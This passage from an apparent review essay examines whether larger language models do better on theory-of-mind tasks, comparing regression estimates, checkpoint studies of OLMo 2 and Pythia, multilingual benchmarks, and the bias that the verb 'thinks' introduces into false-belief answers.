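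Kouwenhoven and colleagues present 0.05 as the effect of size without accounting for any other effects, and consider it consistent with the result from the 41 models. But it is probably the effect for only one combination of model type, belief and cue. Their regression lets the effect of size differ between base and post-trained models, between false and true beliefs, and between explicit and implicit cues. In such regressions, the main coefficient usually gives the effect for a reference combination, not the average effect. The way they interpret their other coefficients suggests that the reference is base models answering false-belief passages with an explicit cue. They found that accuracy on true-belief controls fell as models grew, so the average effect of size would be smaller than 0.05.

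Accuracy varied a good deal between model families and versions in this study too. The typical difference was 0.34 in log-odds, about the same as the effect of 7B parameters.

### Why neither curve supports extrapolation

The two studies also assume different relationships between parameter count and accuracy. Trott and colleagues assume that going from 1B to 10B parameters has the same effect on accuracy as going from 10B to 100B. Kouwenhoven and colleagues assume that an extra billion parameters has the same effect on the log-odds whether the model starts with 1B or 69B. The second assumption gives the largest models in the sample a lot of influence, because the step from 32B to 70B is larger than all the steps below it combined.

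The table shows three accuracy curves for a hypothetical model that scores 55% at 1B parameters. The first two use the published slopes. The third has the same shape as the second, but with a slope chosen so that it meets the first curve at 32B.

| Parameters | 8 points per tenfold increase | Log-odds +0.05 per billion | Log-odds +0.016 per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 10B | 63% | 66% | 59% |
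| 32B | 67% | 85% | 67% |
| 70B | 70% | 97% | 79% |
| 200B | 73% | over 99% | 97% |
| 1,000B | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

The first and third curves stay within about 5 points of each other up to 32B but differ by more than 20 points at 200B. The tests are noisy enough that an experiment on models up to 32B could easily fail to distinguish the two curves. The first curve predicts that a model with a trillion parameters would still do worse than people on these stories, while the third predicts that it would hardly ever be wrong.

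The results at around 70B count against the second curve as a description of overall accuracy, since none of the seven larger models scored above 73.4%. They fit the first curve better, but it can't safely be extended to larger models. A line that rises by 8 points for every tenfold increase in parameter count would eventually pass 100%, so the rise must slow at some point, and no model in either study is large enough to show where.

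### Pairs from the same family

All of this evidence comes from a single plot. Three broader benchmarks cover both smaller and larger models from the same family, so their results show whether size helps with other kinds of social reasoning.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) used 895 short stories of seven types from an earlier benchmark, ToMBench. In one of the persuasion stories, Xiao Hong wants her colleague Xiao Li's bigger office and has to persuade him to leave it. Other stories involve hints, social blunders (faux pas), or words such as "some" that imply a quantity without stating it (scalar implicature). The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly.

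| Story type | Llama 8B → 70B | Qwen3 8B → 32B | Mistral 24B → 123B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 65.1 → 88.7 | 63.9 → 83.3 | 89.7 → 85.2 |
| Hints | 59.0 → 77.0 | 64.0 → 83.0 | 82.0 → 84.0 |
| Strange stories (lies, jokes, sarcasm) | 69.4 → 79.2 | 68.1 → 78.6 | 80.8 → 82.5 |
| Ambiguous stories | 66.3 → 75.5 | 66.3 → 74.0 | 71.9 → 82.1 |
| Faux pas | 67.4 → 73.9 | 68.4 → 70.2 | 74.3 → 75.4 |
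| Persuasion | 54.6 → 60.8 | 57.7 → 62.9 | 60.8 → 63.9 |
| Scalar implicature | 41.9 → 47.4 | 52.9 → 43.2 | 42.2 → 46.1 |
| All stories | 60.8 → 71.3 | 63.3 → 70.0 | 71.1 → 73.5 |

The larger model scores lower than the smaller one in only two of these 21 comparisons. Across all stories, accuracy rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in size for both the Llama and Qwen3 pairs, and by about 3 for the Mistral pair. The Llama and Qwen3 figures are close to the estimate of 8 from the 192 passages, although the tests are very different.

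The gains vary by task. In the Llama and Qwen3 pairs, the larger model scores around 20 points higher than the smaller one on false beliefs and hints, but only 5 or 6 points higher on persuasion. Testing with false-belief stories alone would therefore overstate the improvement on persuasion.

The larger Qwen3 model's lower accuracy on scalar implicature seems to reflect an unusually high score by the smaller one. Qwen3 8B did better on those questions than every other model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, including several that scored much higher than it on other questions.

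### Listing and labelling beliefs

Bawatneh and colleagues also gave the models two harder tasks. In the first, the model listed the story's relevant facts and each character's beliefs. GPT-5 compared each list with a reference list written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the score combined completeness and precision. In the second, the model received the reference list and labeled each item in seven ways, such as whether it was true, who else knew it, and whether the story stated or implied it.

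The larger Llama and Qwen3 models produced better lists for all seven story types, but the larger Mistral model did worse on five of them. Mistral 123B listed only about 10 items per story, compared with 16 for the 24B model and about 25 in the reference lists. About 86% of its items matched the reference, compared with 69% for the smaller model. Its lower score therefore reflects its shorter lists at least as much as worse tracking of beliefs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead of GPT-5, the larger Mistral model scored slightly higher than the smaller one.

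On labelling, the larger model scored lower in two of 21 comparisons, both by less than 1.5 points. The overall gains were large for Llama (from 63% to 80%) and Qwen3 (from 64% to 79%). Part of Qwen3's gain has little to do with reasoning about beliefs, because 14% of the 8B model's outputs were unusable. If all of those were counted as wrong, its accuracy on the rest was about 75%, which would reduce the gap to the 32B model from 15 points to about 4.

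### The same questions in five languages

*XToM* translates existing English tests into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, with human annotators correcting the translations. One part uses conversations in which some people miss what others have said. Another uses stories about moved objects. The figures below are for questions about beliefs, averaged over the five languages, when models were not told to reason step by step.

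| Test | Llama 8B → 70B | Qwen2.5 7B → 72B | Mistral 7B → Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 38% → 52% | 30% → 45% | 27% → 41% |
| Moved objects | 38% → 82% | 46% → 59% | 42% → 62% |

In the conversations, Qwen2.5 72B scored higher than the 7B model in every language. In the stories about moved objects, it scored higher in English (70% against 43%) but lower in Chinese (35% against 42%) and Japanese (46% against 61%). A benchmark in English alone would not have shown that the larger model did worse in some languages.

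The conversations are better evidence than the moved-object stories because they are less likely to have been memorized. Chan and colleagues checked whether two other models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, could reproduce the test material. GPT-4o produced text that matched the moved-object stories or their patterns in 36 of 100 English trials, but neither model reproduced any of the conversations. The check did not include the Llama models, so memory may account for some of the 44-point gain on moved objects.

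In English, Llama 70B answered both factual questions about conversations and questions about the participants' beliefs more accurately than Llama 8B, but the gap between the two kinds of question hardly changed. The 8B model answered 83% of the factual questions and 45% of the belief questions correctly, and the 70B model answered 95% and 59%. Chan and colleagues also found that larger models answered factual questions more consistently across languages, but not necessarily belief questions.

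### Where the larger model loses

Counted together, the larger model lost 11 of 93 comparisons in these two benchmarks.

| Test | Comparisons | Losses | Pair that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniToM, questions | 21 | 2 | Qwen3, Mistral |
| OmniToM, listing beliefs | 21 | 5 | Mistral |
| OmniToM, labelling beliefs | 21 | 2 | Qwen3, Mistral |
| XToM, conversations | 15 | 0 | none |
| XToM, moved objects | 15 | 2 | Qwen2.5 |

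The comparisons are not independent, because the same few models appear repeatedly. Seven of the 11 comparisons that the larger model lost are between Mistral 24B and 123B. The 123B model dates from July 2024 and the 24B model from January 2025, so six months of better data and training may have made up for some of the difference in size.

The 8B Llama model is from version 3.1 and the 70B model is from version 3.3, so some of the larger model's advantage may come from newer training. The larger model scored higher in all 31 comparisons. Only the two Qwen pairs compare models from the same release, so they give the cleanest support for the view that size itself helps. In those pairs, the larger model scored higher in 27 of 31 comparisons.

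### Size against age

A model's release date can matter more than its size. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 tasks from developmental and social psychology, with more than 8,500 items in Chinese and English. Among models of the same family and period, the larger ones scored higher, as with Llama 2 at 7B and 13B and Qwen2.5 at 7B and 72B. But Qwen2.5 7B beat two larger models from 2023, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B. In *OmniToM*, Gemma 3 27B answered only 54% of the questions correctly, fewer than either of the 8B models tested. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to which of two unrelated models will do better.

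The Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55% on *CogToM*, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. Like the rise across earlier GPT models, this rise does not measure the effect of size, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.1's size. GPT-5.1 also helped to write the test items, which may have favoured it.

Even a published size can be ambiguous. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that did about as well as GPT-5.1, has 235B parameters but uses only about 22B of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts and also used in Mixtral, makes it unclear which number to use when plotting accuracy against size.

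All the models in the three benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. Among the models tested, however, neither larger nor newer ones did much better on one group of tasks. When Tong and colleagues asked what another person could perceive, for example from a different position in a room, the median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

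## Why larger models can err when a character knows the truth

Across the 192 passages, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that accuracy rises steeply with model size on false-belief passages, where the character misses the move, but falls on true-belief passages, where the character sees it. Young children, by contrast, find true beliefs easier. Adults, like the models, do worse on the true-belief passages, but only slightly, and the gap in models is much wider.

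### Ed's keys

In one of the 12 scenarios, Ed comes home, leaves his keys in the hall and puts his bag in the study. Seana then moves the keys to the study, either while Ed watches or while he is in the bathroom. The passage ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the".

The table gives the accuracy of the four OLMo 2 models at the end of their main pretraining phase. It uses Ed's story as the example, but each figure is an average over 48 passages from all 12 scenarios.

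| Ed and the move | Ending | Right answer | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed it | "thinks" | hall | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Missed it | "goes to get" | hall | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Watched it | "thinks" | study | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Watched it | "goes to get" | study | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The 13B model shows the pattern most clearly. When the character missed the move, it is right 94% of the time after "thinks" but only 54% after "goes to get", which is close to guessing. When the character watched the move, it is right 90% of the time after "goes to get" but only 19% after "thinks". In most of the passages where Ed watched and the prompt ends in "thinks", the model's answer is that Ed thinks the keys are in the hall, though he just saw them moved out of it.

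Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this pattern, which they call a crossover, across their 17 models. In their regression, replacing "thinks" with an action lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.11 for false beliefs. For true beliefs, an interaction term of 2.07 reverses the effect, so the same change raises the log-odds by 0.96. If a base model were right half the time after "thinks", the change would lower its accuracy to about 25% on false beliefs and raise it to about 72% on true ones.

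What Ed saw has more influence on the answers of larger OLMo 2 models, which suggests that they do not lose track of it. The 1B model names the original location, the hall, only 3 percentage points more often when Ed missed the move than when he watched it. This gap grows to 15 points at 7B, 28 at 13B and 46 at 32B. For people, an accuracy of 83% implies a gap of about 65 points.

Larger models are less accurate on true beliefs because they name the original location more often overall. That location is the correct answer in exactly half the passages. The 1B and 7B models name it in about a quarter, the 13B model in 60% and the 32B model in 68%. Most of the drop in accuracy occurs in passages that end in "thinks".

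Accuracy on those true-belief passages drops from 69% at 7B to 19% at 13B, then recovers to 35% at 32B. This looks like the dip and recovery that Wu and Lo found on hard exam questions. But the recovery could easily be noise, because the results come from four models with one training run each, and accuracy on true beliefs after "goes to get" is still falling at 32B.

### What "thinks" implies

Someone who is sure the keys are in the hall would normally say "Ed knows the keys are in the hall". Saying "Ed thinks" suggests the speaker has doubts or knows that Ed is wrong. Linguists call this weak implication an anti-presupposition. If people mostly use "thinks" for doubtful or mistaken beliefs, a model trained on their words will learn to predict a mistake after it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this association combines with another, that stories with this plot usually have a mistaken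 character.

The explanation accounts for both halves of the crossover, because the same bias towards "Ed is wrong" produces the right answer when he didn't see the move and the wrong answer when he did. It may also explain why the verb hardly affects the 1B model. Trott and colleagues point out that a model can learn that "thinks" goes with false statements only if it also represents how likely the statements are to be true.

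Some independent evidence suggests that such verbs affect models' judgements of truth. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models whether statements about history, science and other subjects were true. For true statements, average accuracy was 86% when the question stood alone, 92% after "I know that..." and 84% after "I believe that...". "Know" changed accuracy more than "believe" did, so the results are stronger evidence for the general effect than for the specific claim about doubt.

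The same study found a different error in the opposite direction. When a user stated a false belief and asked "Do I believe that?", many models answered no, apparently because the statement was untrue. Llama 3 70B was right 83% of the time and the 8B model 56%, but GPT-4 was right only 22% of the time and GPT-3.5 51%. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not consistently follow size. The GPT comparison is poor evidence for that because GPT-4's size is unknown.

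### Adding and subtracting "thinks"

The crossover appears in OLMo 2 before any post-training, so instruction tuning cannot be the cause. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 pretraining checkpoints of each model, counting an answer as correct only if the model was right with both endings. As training went on, the gap between true-belief and false-belief scores widened, with the smaller models scoring higher on true beliefs and the larger ones on false beliefs.

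This happens fairly late in training. The 7B model passed 80% on a broad test of grammar within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the 192 passages. Its scores also fluctuated considerably between checkpoints, so it is hard to say when the crossover begins.

To test whether the wording causes the errors, the researchers steered OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which means they changed its internal activations. They took the activations at the last token of passages ending in "thinks" and subtracted those for matching passages ending in "goes to get". The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the difference between the two endings. They then added this "think" vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, as the model processed other passages. They built the vector for each scenario from the other 11, so it could not carry information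 about the scenario being tested.

Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12 of the network, where it had these effects on accuracy:

| Ed and the move | Ending | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed it | "thinks" | lower | lower |
| Missed it | "goes to get" | higher | lower |
| Watched it | "thinks" | little change | higher |
| Watched it | "goes to get" | lower | higher |

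Most of these changes fit the explanation. Adding the vector makes an action ending work more like "thinks", and subtracting it reverses some of the drop in true-belief accuracy that "thinks" causes. The exception is the top left cell, where adding the vector made the result worse when it should have helped or made no difference. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the vector is redundant there because the prompt already contains "thinks", and that adding it may disrupt the model.

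The experiment shows that some difference between the endings changes the answers, but it is less clear that the meaning of "thinks" is responsible. The endings also differ in grammar, and one describes an action while the other describes a state of mind. A vector that only made the original location more likely would produce nearly the same table. Repeating the experiment with "knows" or "believes" would help to distinguish these explanations, and the researchers call for tests with more verbs and with factual questions.

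Steering a single 7B model also doesn't show what changes with model size. A comparison across the OLMo 2 family could show whether the vector has a stronger effect in the larger models.

### The same effect in people

Humans respond to the verb too. Trott and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 613 participants in the original experiment and found that participants named the original location more often after "thinks" than after an action. "Thinks" raised the log-odds of this answer by 1.02, which multiplies the odds by about 2.8. The median increase among their 41 models was almost the same, at 1.08.

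Whether the character saw the move had a much larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models. In people, this effect usually outweighs the hint in the word "thinks", but in many models it doesn't.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that it is fair to attribute theory of mind to a model only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. This standard looks too strict, because adults would not quite meet it either.

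The two teams disagree about whether the effect of the verb grows with model size. Trott and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters strengthens it by 2.04 in log-odds (standard error 0.63), twice the verb's whole effect in people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at every size, changing by only 0.01 per billion parameters. They attribute the disagreement to the additional models that Trott and colleagues used.

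The estimates may also differ because Trott and colleagues measured which location a model chose across all the passages, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' estimate probably applies only to base models on false beliefs. It is also less precise than it looks, because the interval runs from 0 to 0.03 per billion parameters, and 0.03 would add up to about 2 between the smallest models and the 70B ones. Trott and colleagues' estimate may be strongly influenced by a few extreme values, since the effects in individual models ranged from 1.5 in the opposite direction to 11.67 in the expected one.

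In OLMo 2, the word "thinks" raises the share of answers naming the original location by 3 percentage points at 1B, 42 at 7B, 55 at 13B and 27 at 32B. All seven of the larger models that Trott and colleagues tested also showed the effect. It seems that very small models show little of it and larger ones usually show some, but it is unclear whether the effect keeps growing beyond about 10B.

### The transparent bag

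GPT-3.5 had shown a similar tendency in early 2023, soon after Kosinski reported that it solved most of his false-belief tasks. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the story of Sam and the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. It also favoured chocolate in versions where Sam could not read, where a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and where she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

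Four changes to a second story had similar results. In that story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. This question is not entirely fair, because the altered story also says that neither man knows what happened while they were away.

Ullman gave GPT-3.5 each of the eight altered stories with two different endings to complete. One used "believes" or "thinks", and the other did not mention a belief, such as "She loves eating" or "John will look for the cat in the". In all eight stories, the wrong answer was more probable after the belief ending. For the transparent bag, its probability was 95% after the belief ending and 36% after "She loves eating", where GPT-3.5 favoured the correct answer, popcorn. This fits the later findings about "thinks",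 but the verb cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer after both endings in the other seven stories.

Tiny changes in the text could also affect the model's answers. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that the model made an error in the transparent bag story with both endings. He later traced one of the errors to an extra space before a sentence.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. He compares the model to a machine that answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its score of 99% would be misleading, because a machine that had learned to multiply would not fail in this way. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of the 40 original tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios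 for them. On this view, a few selected failures are weak evidence of a model's general ability.

Each has a point, because they are asking different questions. One clear failure can show that a model lacks a general method, but not how often it fails. Kosinski's later controls addressed how often models fail, as do the 192 passages, where the failures are not isolated. OLMo 2 13B gets 39 of the 48 true-belief passages ending in "thinks" wrong, and those passages were not chosen because the model had failed them.

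Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, had meanwhile expanded Ullman's examples into a larger test. To each of Kosinski's stories they added true-belief versions and up to four of Ullman's alterations, for 183 questions in total. Accuracy fell on the altered stories, and they concluded that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. They also gave 15 models five other sets of social reasoning questions. On the set about social blunders, even the best model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer.

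Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models, including five sizes of Google's FLAN-T5, but they mainly compare the best model on each test, which does not isolate the effect of size. Ullman tested only GPT-3.5. Both studies are good evidence that success on the standard stories can be fragile, but very little evidence about whether it is less fragile in larger models.

### What a failed alteration measures

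A model can also fail an altered story for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story in small steps to find out why the transparent bag causes errors. They found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappear when the story states this explicitly. In those cases the model had missed a fact about transparent plastic, and could work out Sam's belief once it had that fact.

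Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, make this criticism more generally. They argue that as researchers write harder alterations to catch better models, the stories require more physical knowledge, memory and careful reading, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence about theory of mind. In an experiment by Strachan and colleagues, people also did worse on altered stories, though still much better than the models.

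The wording of a story can also mislead. In one of Shapira and colleagues' items, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label reads "video files". A new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The right answer is that she believes him, but Hu and colleagues point out that "confusingly" prepares the reader for someone to be confused. This is more of a problem in written stories than in acted ones, because readers assume a writer mentions a detail for a reason.

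Missing world knowledge is an unlikely cause of the true-belief errors on the 192 passages, since the story explicitly has Ed watch the keys move, and the 13B model is right 90% of the time when the passage ends in "goes to get". The objection about wording fits these errors much better. "Ed thinks the keys are in the" is a slightly odd thing to write after a story in which Ed has watched the move, and a reader could reasonably suspect a trick. The model errs by giving this hint more weight than the plain statement that Ed watched.

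Passing a test can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a company trains its model on published failure cases until it passes them, without changing how the model solves such problems. Ullman expected that models with more parameters, data and training might pass his altered tasks, and joked that publishing them would make future testing harder. If a large commercial model now passes the transparent-bag task, the reason may be its size or the presence of that task in its training data.

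Hu and colleagues care more about how a model reaches its answers than whether those answers match people's. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some further analyses of Gemma 2 27B. They found a group of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The heads do this for a character's false belief, but also for a photograph that no longer matches the scene and in tasks that use no natural language.

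This finding makes it harder to classify the model's behavior as either theory of mind or a shallow shortcut. Detecting a mismatch is a real and general computation, but it is not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs. Because they studied mainly one model, their results cannot show whether mismatch detection gets stronger with size.

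### Fruit and films

Another way to test for a general method is to compare a model's answers to two problems with the same logic. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. In the first problem, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked which container Jason would open in 243 combinations of what he believes each contains, what each actually contains and which fruit he likes.

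GPT-4o's answers agreed more closely with a simple model of human reasoning that weighs Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking than with versions missing one or more of these parts. In this sense GPT-4o's predictions were coherent, but this was not a hard test because the full model's answer is "box" 85% of the time.

In the second problem, someone at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The genres replace the fruit and the waiting time replaces the walk, so every situation in one problem has a counterpart in the other. If GPT-4o applied the same principles to both, its predictions should have matched almost perfectly, but their correlation was only 0.48. When it inferred from an action what the character believed, the correlation was 0.78, but when it inferred what the character wanted, the correlation was 0.18.

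Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's predictions about actions were consistent with its inferences about beliefs and desires within each problem. For example, if it infers that Jason dislikes oranges because he walks to the basket, it should also predict that he will walk to the basket when told that he dislikes oranges and the situation is otherwise the same. Its predictions and inferences were not reliably consistent in this way, even under a lenient rule that accepted any inferred belief or desire that would lead to the action.

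This self-consistency check is the more convincing result because it does not depend on the two problems being equivalent. A consistent reasoner could treat them differently, since waiting an extra 85 minutes is much worse than walking 50 steps. The researchers also did not report how closely people's own answers to the two problems correlate, so it is hard to say how low 0.48 is.

They ran the tests in November 2024 on one model of undisclosed size. They acknowledge that a larger model with more training data might develop a consistent theory of mind, or might just keep getting better at social tasks without one. Accuracy on false-belief stories would rise in both cases. Running the same tests on an open-weight family could begin to distinguish them. If the models are developing a consistent theory of mind, the answers to the two problems, and the predictions and inferences within each,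 should agree more closely as the models grow. Otherwise, they should not.

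## Training data and post-training as conditions for gains from size

Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B are almost the same size, but only OLMo 2 13B does better than chance on the 192 passages. Pythia 12B trained on 299 billion tokens and OLMo 2 13B on 5 trillion, about 17 times as many.

Rivière and colleagues used this contrast to find out when size helps. They tested four Pythia models, from 14M to 12B parameters, and the 1B, 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, using checkpoints from throughout pretraining. All four Pythia models stayed at chance, as did OLMo 2 1B, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, late in pretraining.

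### Large models with little data, small models with a lot

The table shows how often six of the models chose the object's original location, averaged over their checkpoints. That location is correct only when the character missed the move. The computation figures are estimates based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Tokens | Computation (10²² operations) | Missed the move | Watched it | Difference |
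|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 299B | 0.2 | 49% | 47% | +2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 299B | 1.2 | 40% | 42% | −2 |
| Pythia 12B | 299B | 2.2 | 34% | 36% | −2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4,000B | 2.4 | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3,900B | 16 | 45% | 39% | +6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5,000B | 39 | 49% | 36% | +13 |

Pythia 12B answers 64% of the true-belief passages correctly, as many as OLMo 2 13B, but only because it usually chooses the new location, whether or not the character saw the move. The averages include many early checkpoints, from before any model had learned much, so they understate how well the two larger OLMo 2 models did by the end of training.

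To test whether size and data depend on each other, Rivière and colleagues fitted a regression with an interaction term:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × tokens + b₃ × size × tokens + (terms for the type of passage)

Size and tokens are both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The effect of one extra standard deviation of size is b₁ + b₃ × tokens, so a positive b₃ means that size helps more in models with more training. The estimate for b₃ is 0.07 (standard error 0.008). This would move a model only from 50% to just under 52%, but it is an average over every type of passage and every stage of pretraining. The standard error is probably too small, because all the answers come from only seven models.

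The two families also differ in their training text and design, so the number of tokens may not be the only reason for the gap. OLMo 2's checkpoints give some evidence that the number of tokens matters. In the tests by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B began to score consistently above chance after about as many tokens as Pythia was trained on in total.

Rivière and colleagues conclude that neither size nor data is enough alone. Their results also fit a simpler rule, that a model needs enough total training computation, however it is divided between size and data. OLMo 2 1B, a small model trained on a lot of data, and Pythia 12B, a larger model trained on much less, used about the same amount of computation, and both failed. OLMo 2 7B used about seven times as much as either, and the 13B model about 16 times as much. The simpler rule would be close to Du and colleagues' finding that,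 on other tests, models with the same pretraining loss did equally well whatever their size. Published checkpoints allow a direct test of the rule, since OLMo 2 13B had used about as much computation after 2.1 trillion tokens as the 7B model had by the end of its pretraining.

### Why the 41 models showed no effect of tokens

Trott and colleagues studied 41 models and found that parameter count predicted accuracy but the number of training tokens did not. Three of the five researchers also worked on the checkpoint study, whose results are compatible with these.

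One difference is that the regression on the 41 models has no interaction term. Suppose extra tokens add nothing to a small model's accuracy and 16 points to a large one's. With equal numbers of small and large models, a regression without the interaction would estimate a gain of 8 points from tokens, which is wrong for both. But in this example it would also halve the estimated effect of size, so the missing term cannot by itself explain why size was significant and tokens were not.

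The choice of models probably matters more. Token counts differ mainly between families, and the five families also differ in their data and design. Size varies widely within three of them. The sample therefore provides much better evidence about size than about tokens, and the regression could easily have missed a real effect of tokens.

The two studies also address different questions. Trott and colleagues tested only finished models, so their result concerns whether models with longer full training runs do better than models with shorter ones. Rivière and colleagues followed each model from the start of pretraining, when it knew almost nothing, so it would be very surprising if the number of training tokens made no difference over that range.

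### Late turns in the training curves

OLMo 2 7B and 13B changed in opposite directions, which overall accuracy does not show. The evidence comes from comparing the pretraining averages from Rivière and colleagues with the scores that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for the end of the main phase. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 61% to 84% on true beliefs but fell from 45% to 30% on false ones. The 13B model's accuracy rose from 49% to 74% on false beliefs but fell from 64% to 54% on true ones. The two teams calculated word probabilities differently, so small differences between their figures mean little, but these differences are large.

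Rivière and colleagues describe two sudden changes in the 13B model near the end of pretraining. Its accuracy dropped below chance on true-belief passages ending in "thinks" and rose above chance on false-belief passages ending in an action such as "goes to get". The next table breaks down how often the model chose the original location.

| The character and the move | Ending | Average over pretraining | End of main phase |
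|---|---|---|---|
| Missed it | "thinks" | 68% | 94% |
| Missed it | "goes to get" | 30% | 54% |
| Watched it | "thinks" | 50% | 81% |
| Watched it | "goes to get" | 22% | 10% |

A stronger preference for the original location could have caused both the drop and the rise, because the model would get more false-belief passages right and more true-belief passages wrong. The first three rows fit this explanation, with increases of 25 to 31 points, but in the last row the model chose the original location less often.

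The last row suggests that the model also learned something about what characters know. After "goes to get", the difference between a character who missed the move and one who watched it grew from 8 points to 44. After "thinks", the difference averaged 18 points and ended at 13. So the 13B model became more sensitive to what the character saw only in the passages that do not mention a belief.

The changes also show up in the log-odds, so they are not just an effect of scores crossing the line between right and wrong. It is less clear that they were abrupt, because Rivière and colleagues chose checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, which leaves the widest gaps at the end. If each checkpoint had been trained on twice as many tokens as the one before, the last gap would cover half of pretraining, and a change that took a trillion tokens could look like a single step.

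Kouwenhoven and colleagues spaced their checkpoints evenly, about one every 100 billion tokens for the 13B model. But the fluctuations they found in the 7B model suggest that a sharp move between two checkpoints may partly be noise. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training, which could produce late changes that do not come from the extra text. The evidence shows that these changes were large and came late, but not that they were sudden, and one model's training run cannot show whether ability jumps with size.

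### What Marta thinks

A reader who understands a false-belief story should also know its plain facts. Psychologists call a mental representation of such facts a situation model. Rivière and colleagues tested whether OLMo 2 13B had one by giving the same 192 stories new endings.

In one story, David stores wine in the garage. Marta then moves it to the fridge, either while David watches or while he is out buying snacks. The researchers added four kinds of unfinished sentence to the stories, for 768 passages in total. They used these sentences to ask where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the first place and who moved it to the second.

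OLMo 2 13B learned to answer the questions about location and the question about who moved the object earlier in pretraining than the questions about belief, and answered them more accurately. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs depends on tracking facts, but the order doesn't prove that dependence. The questions were worded like the stories, so the model may have answered some of them by matching phrases.

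The model did badly on the fourth question. It tended to favour Marta over David when asked who had put the wine in the garage, and this bias lasted throughout pretraining. The bias remained when the researchers used "put" for both characters, so it was not due only to the original sentences using "put" for one and "moved" for the other.

The other test was about Marta's own belief. She moved the wine, so she always knows that it is in the fridge. But OLMo 2 13B on average gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The only other model to make this error was Pythia 14M, which is about a thousand times smaller.

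The "thinks" effect is a large part of the reason. In a regression on the 13B model's answers, using "thinks" instead of an action shifted the log-odds towards the garage by 3.19, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about nine. What David knew also affected the answer, although the question was not about him. When he had missed the move, the log-odds shifted a further 1.35 towards the garage, or a factor of about 2.5. (The paper's labels for these coefficients imply the opposite direction, but its text is clear about which way the model erred.)

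A model could make the second error if it detected that someone in the story was mistaken but did not track who. In a Qwen model, Sahin and colleagues found attention heads that respond to any mismatch with reality. Such heads could in principle behave this way, but nobody has looked for them in OLMo 2.

The Marta result makes the 13B model's 94% on false beliefs after "thinks" much less impressive. A model that outputs "garage" after "thinks", no matter who is thinking, would get those passages right without using information about what David saw. Rivière and colleagues regard false-belief passages without a belief verb as the best test of reasoning about minds, and on those passages the model scores only slightly above chance at the end of pretraining.

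They describe the model's picture of the story as partly coherent. This seems fair, though the new questions have no human baseline, and the odd use of "thinks" might mislead some people about Marta too.

### From base model to chatbot

The training curves cover only the period before post-training. In post-training, OLMo 2 goes through instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The preference tuning uses direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of replies to the same request to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the other.

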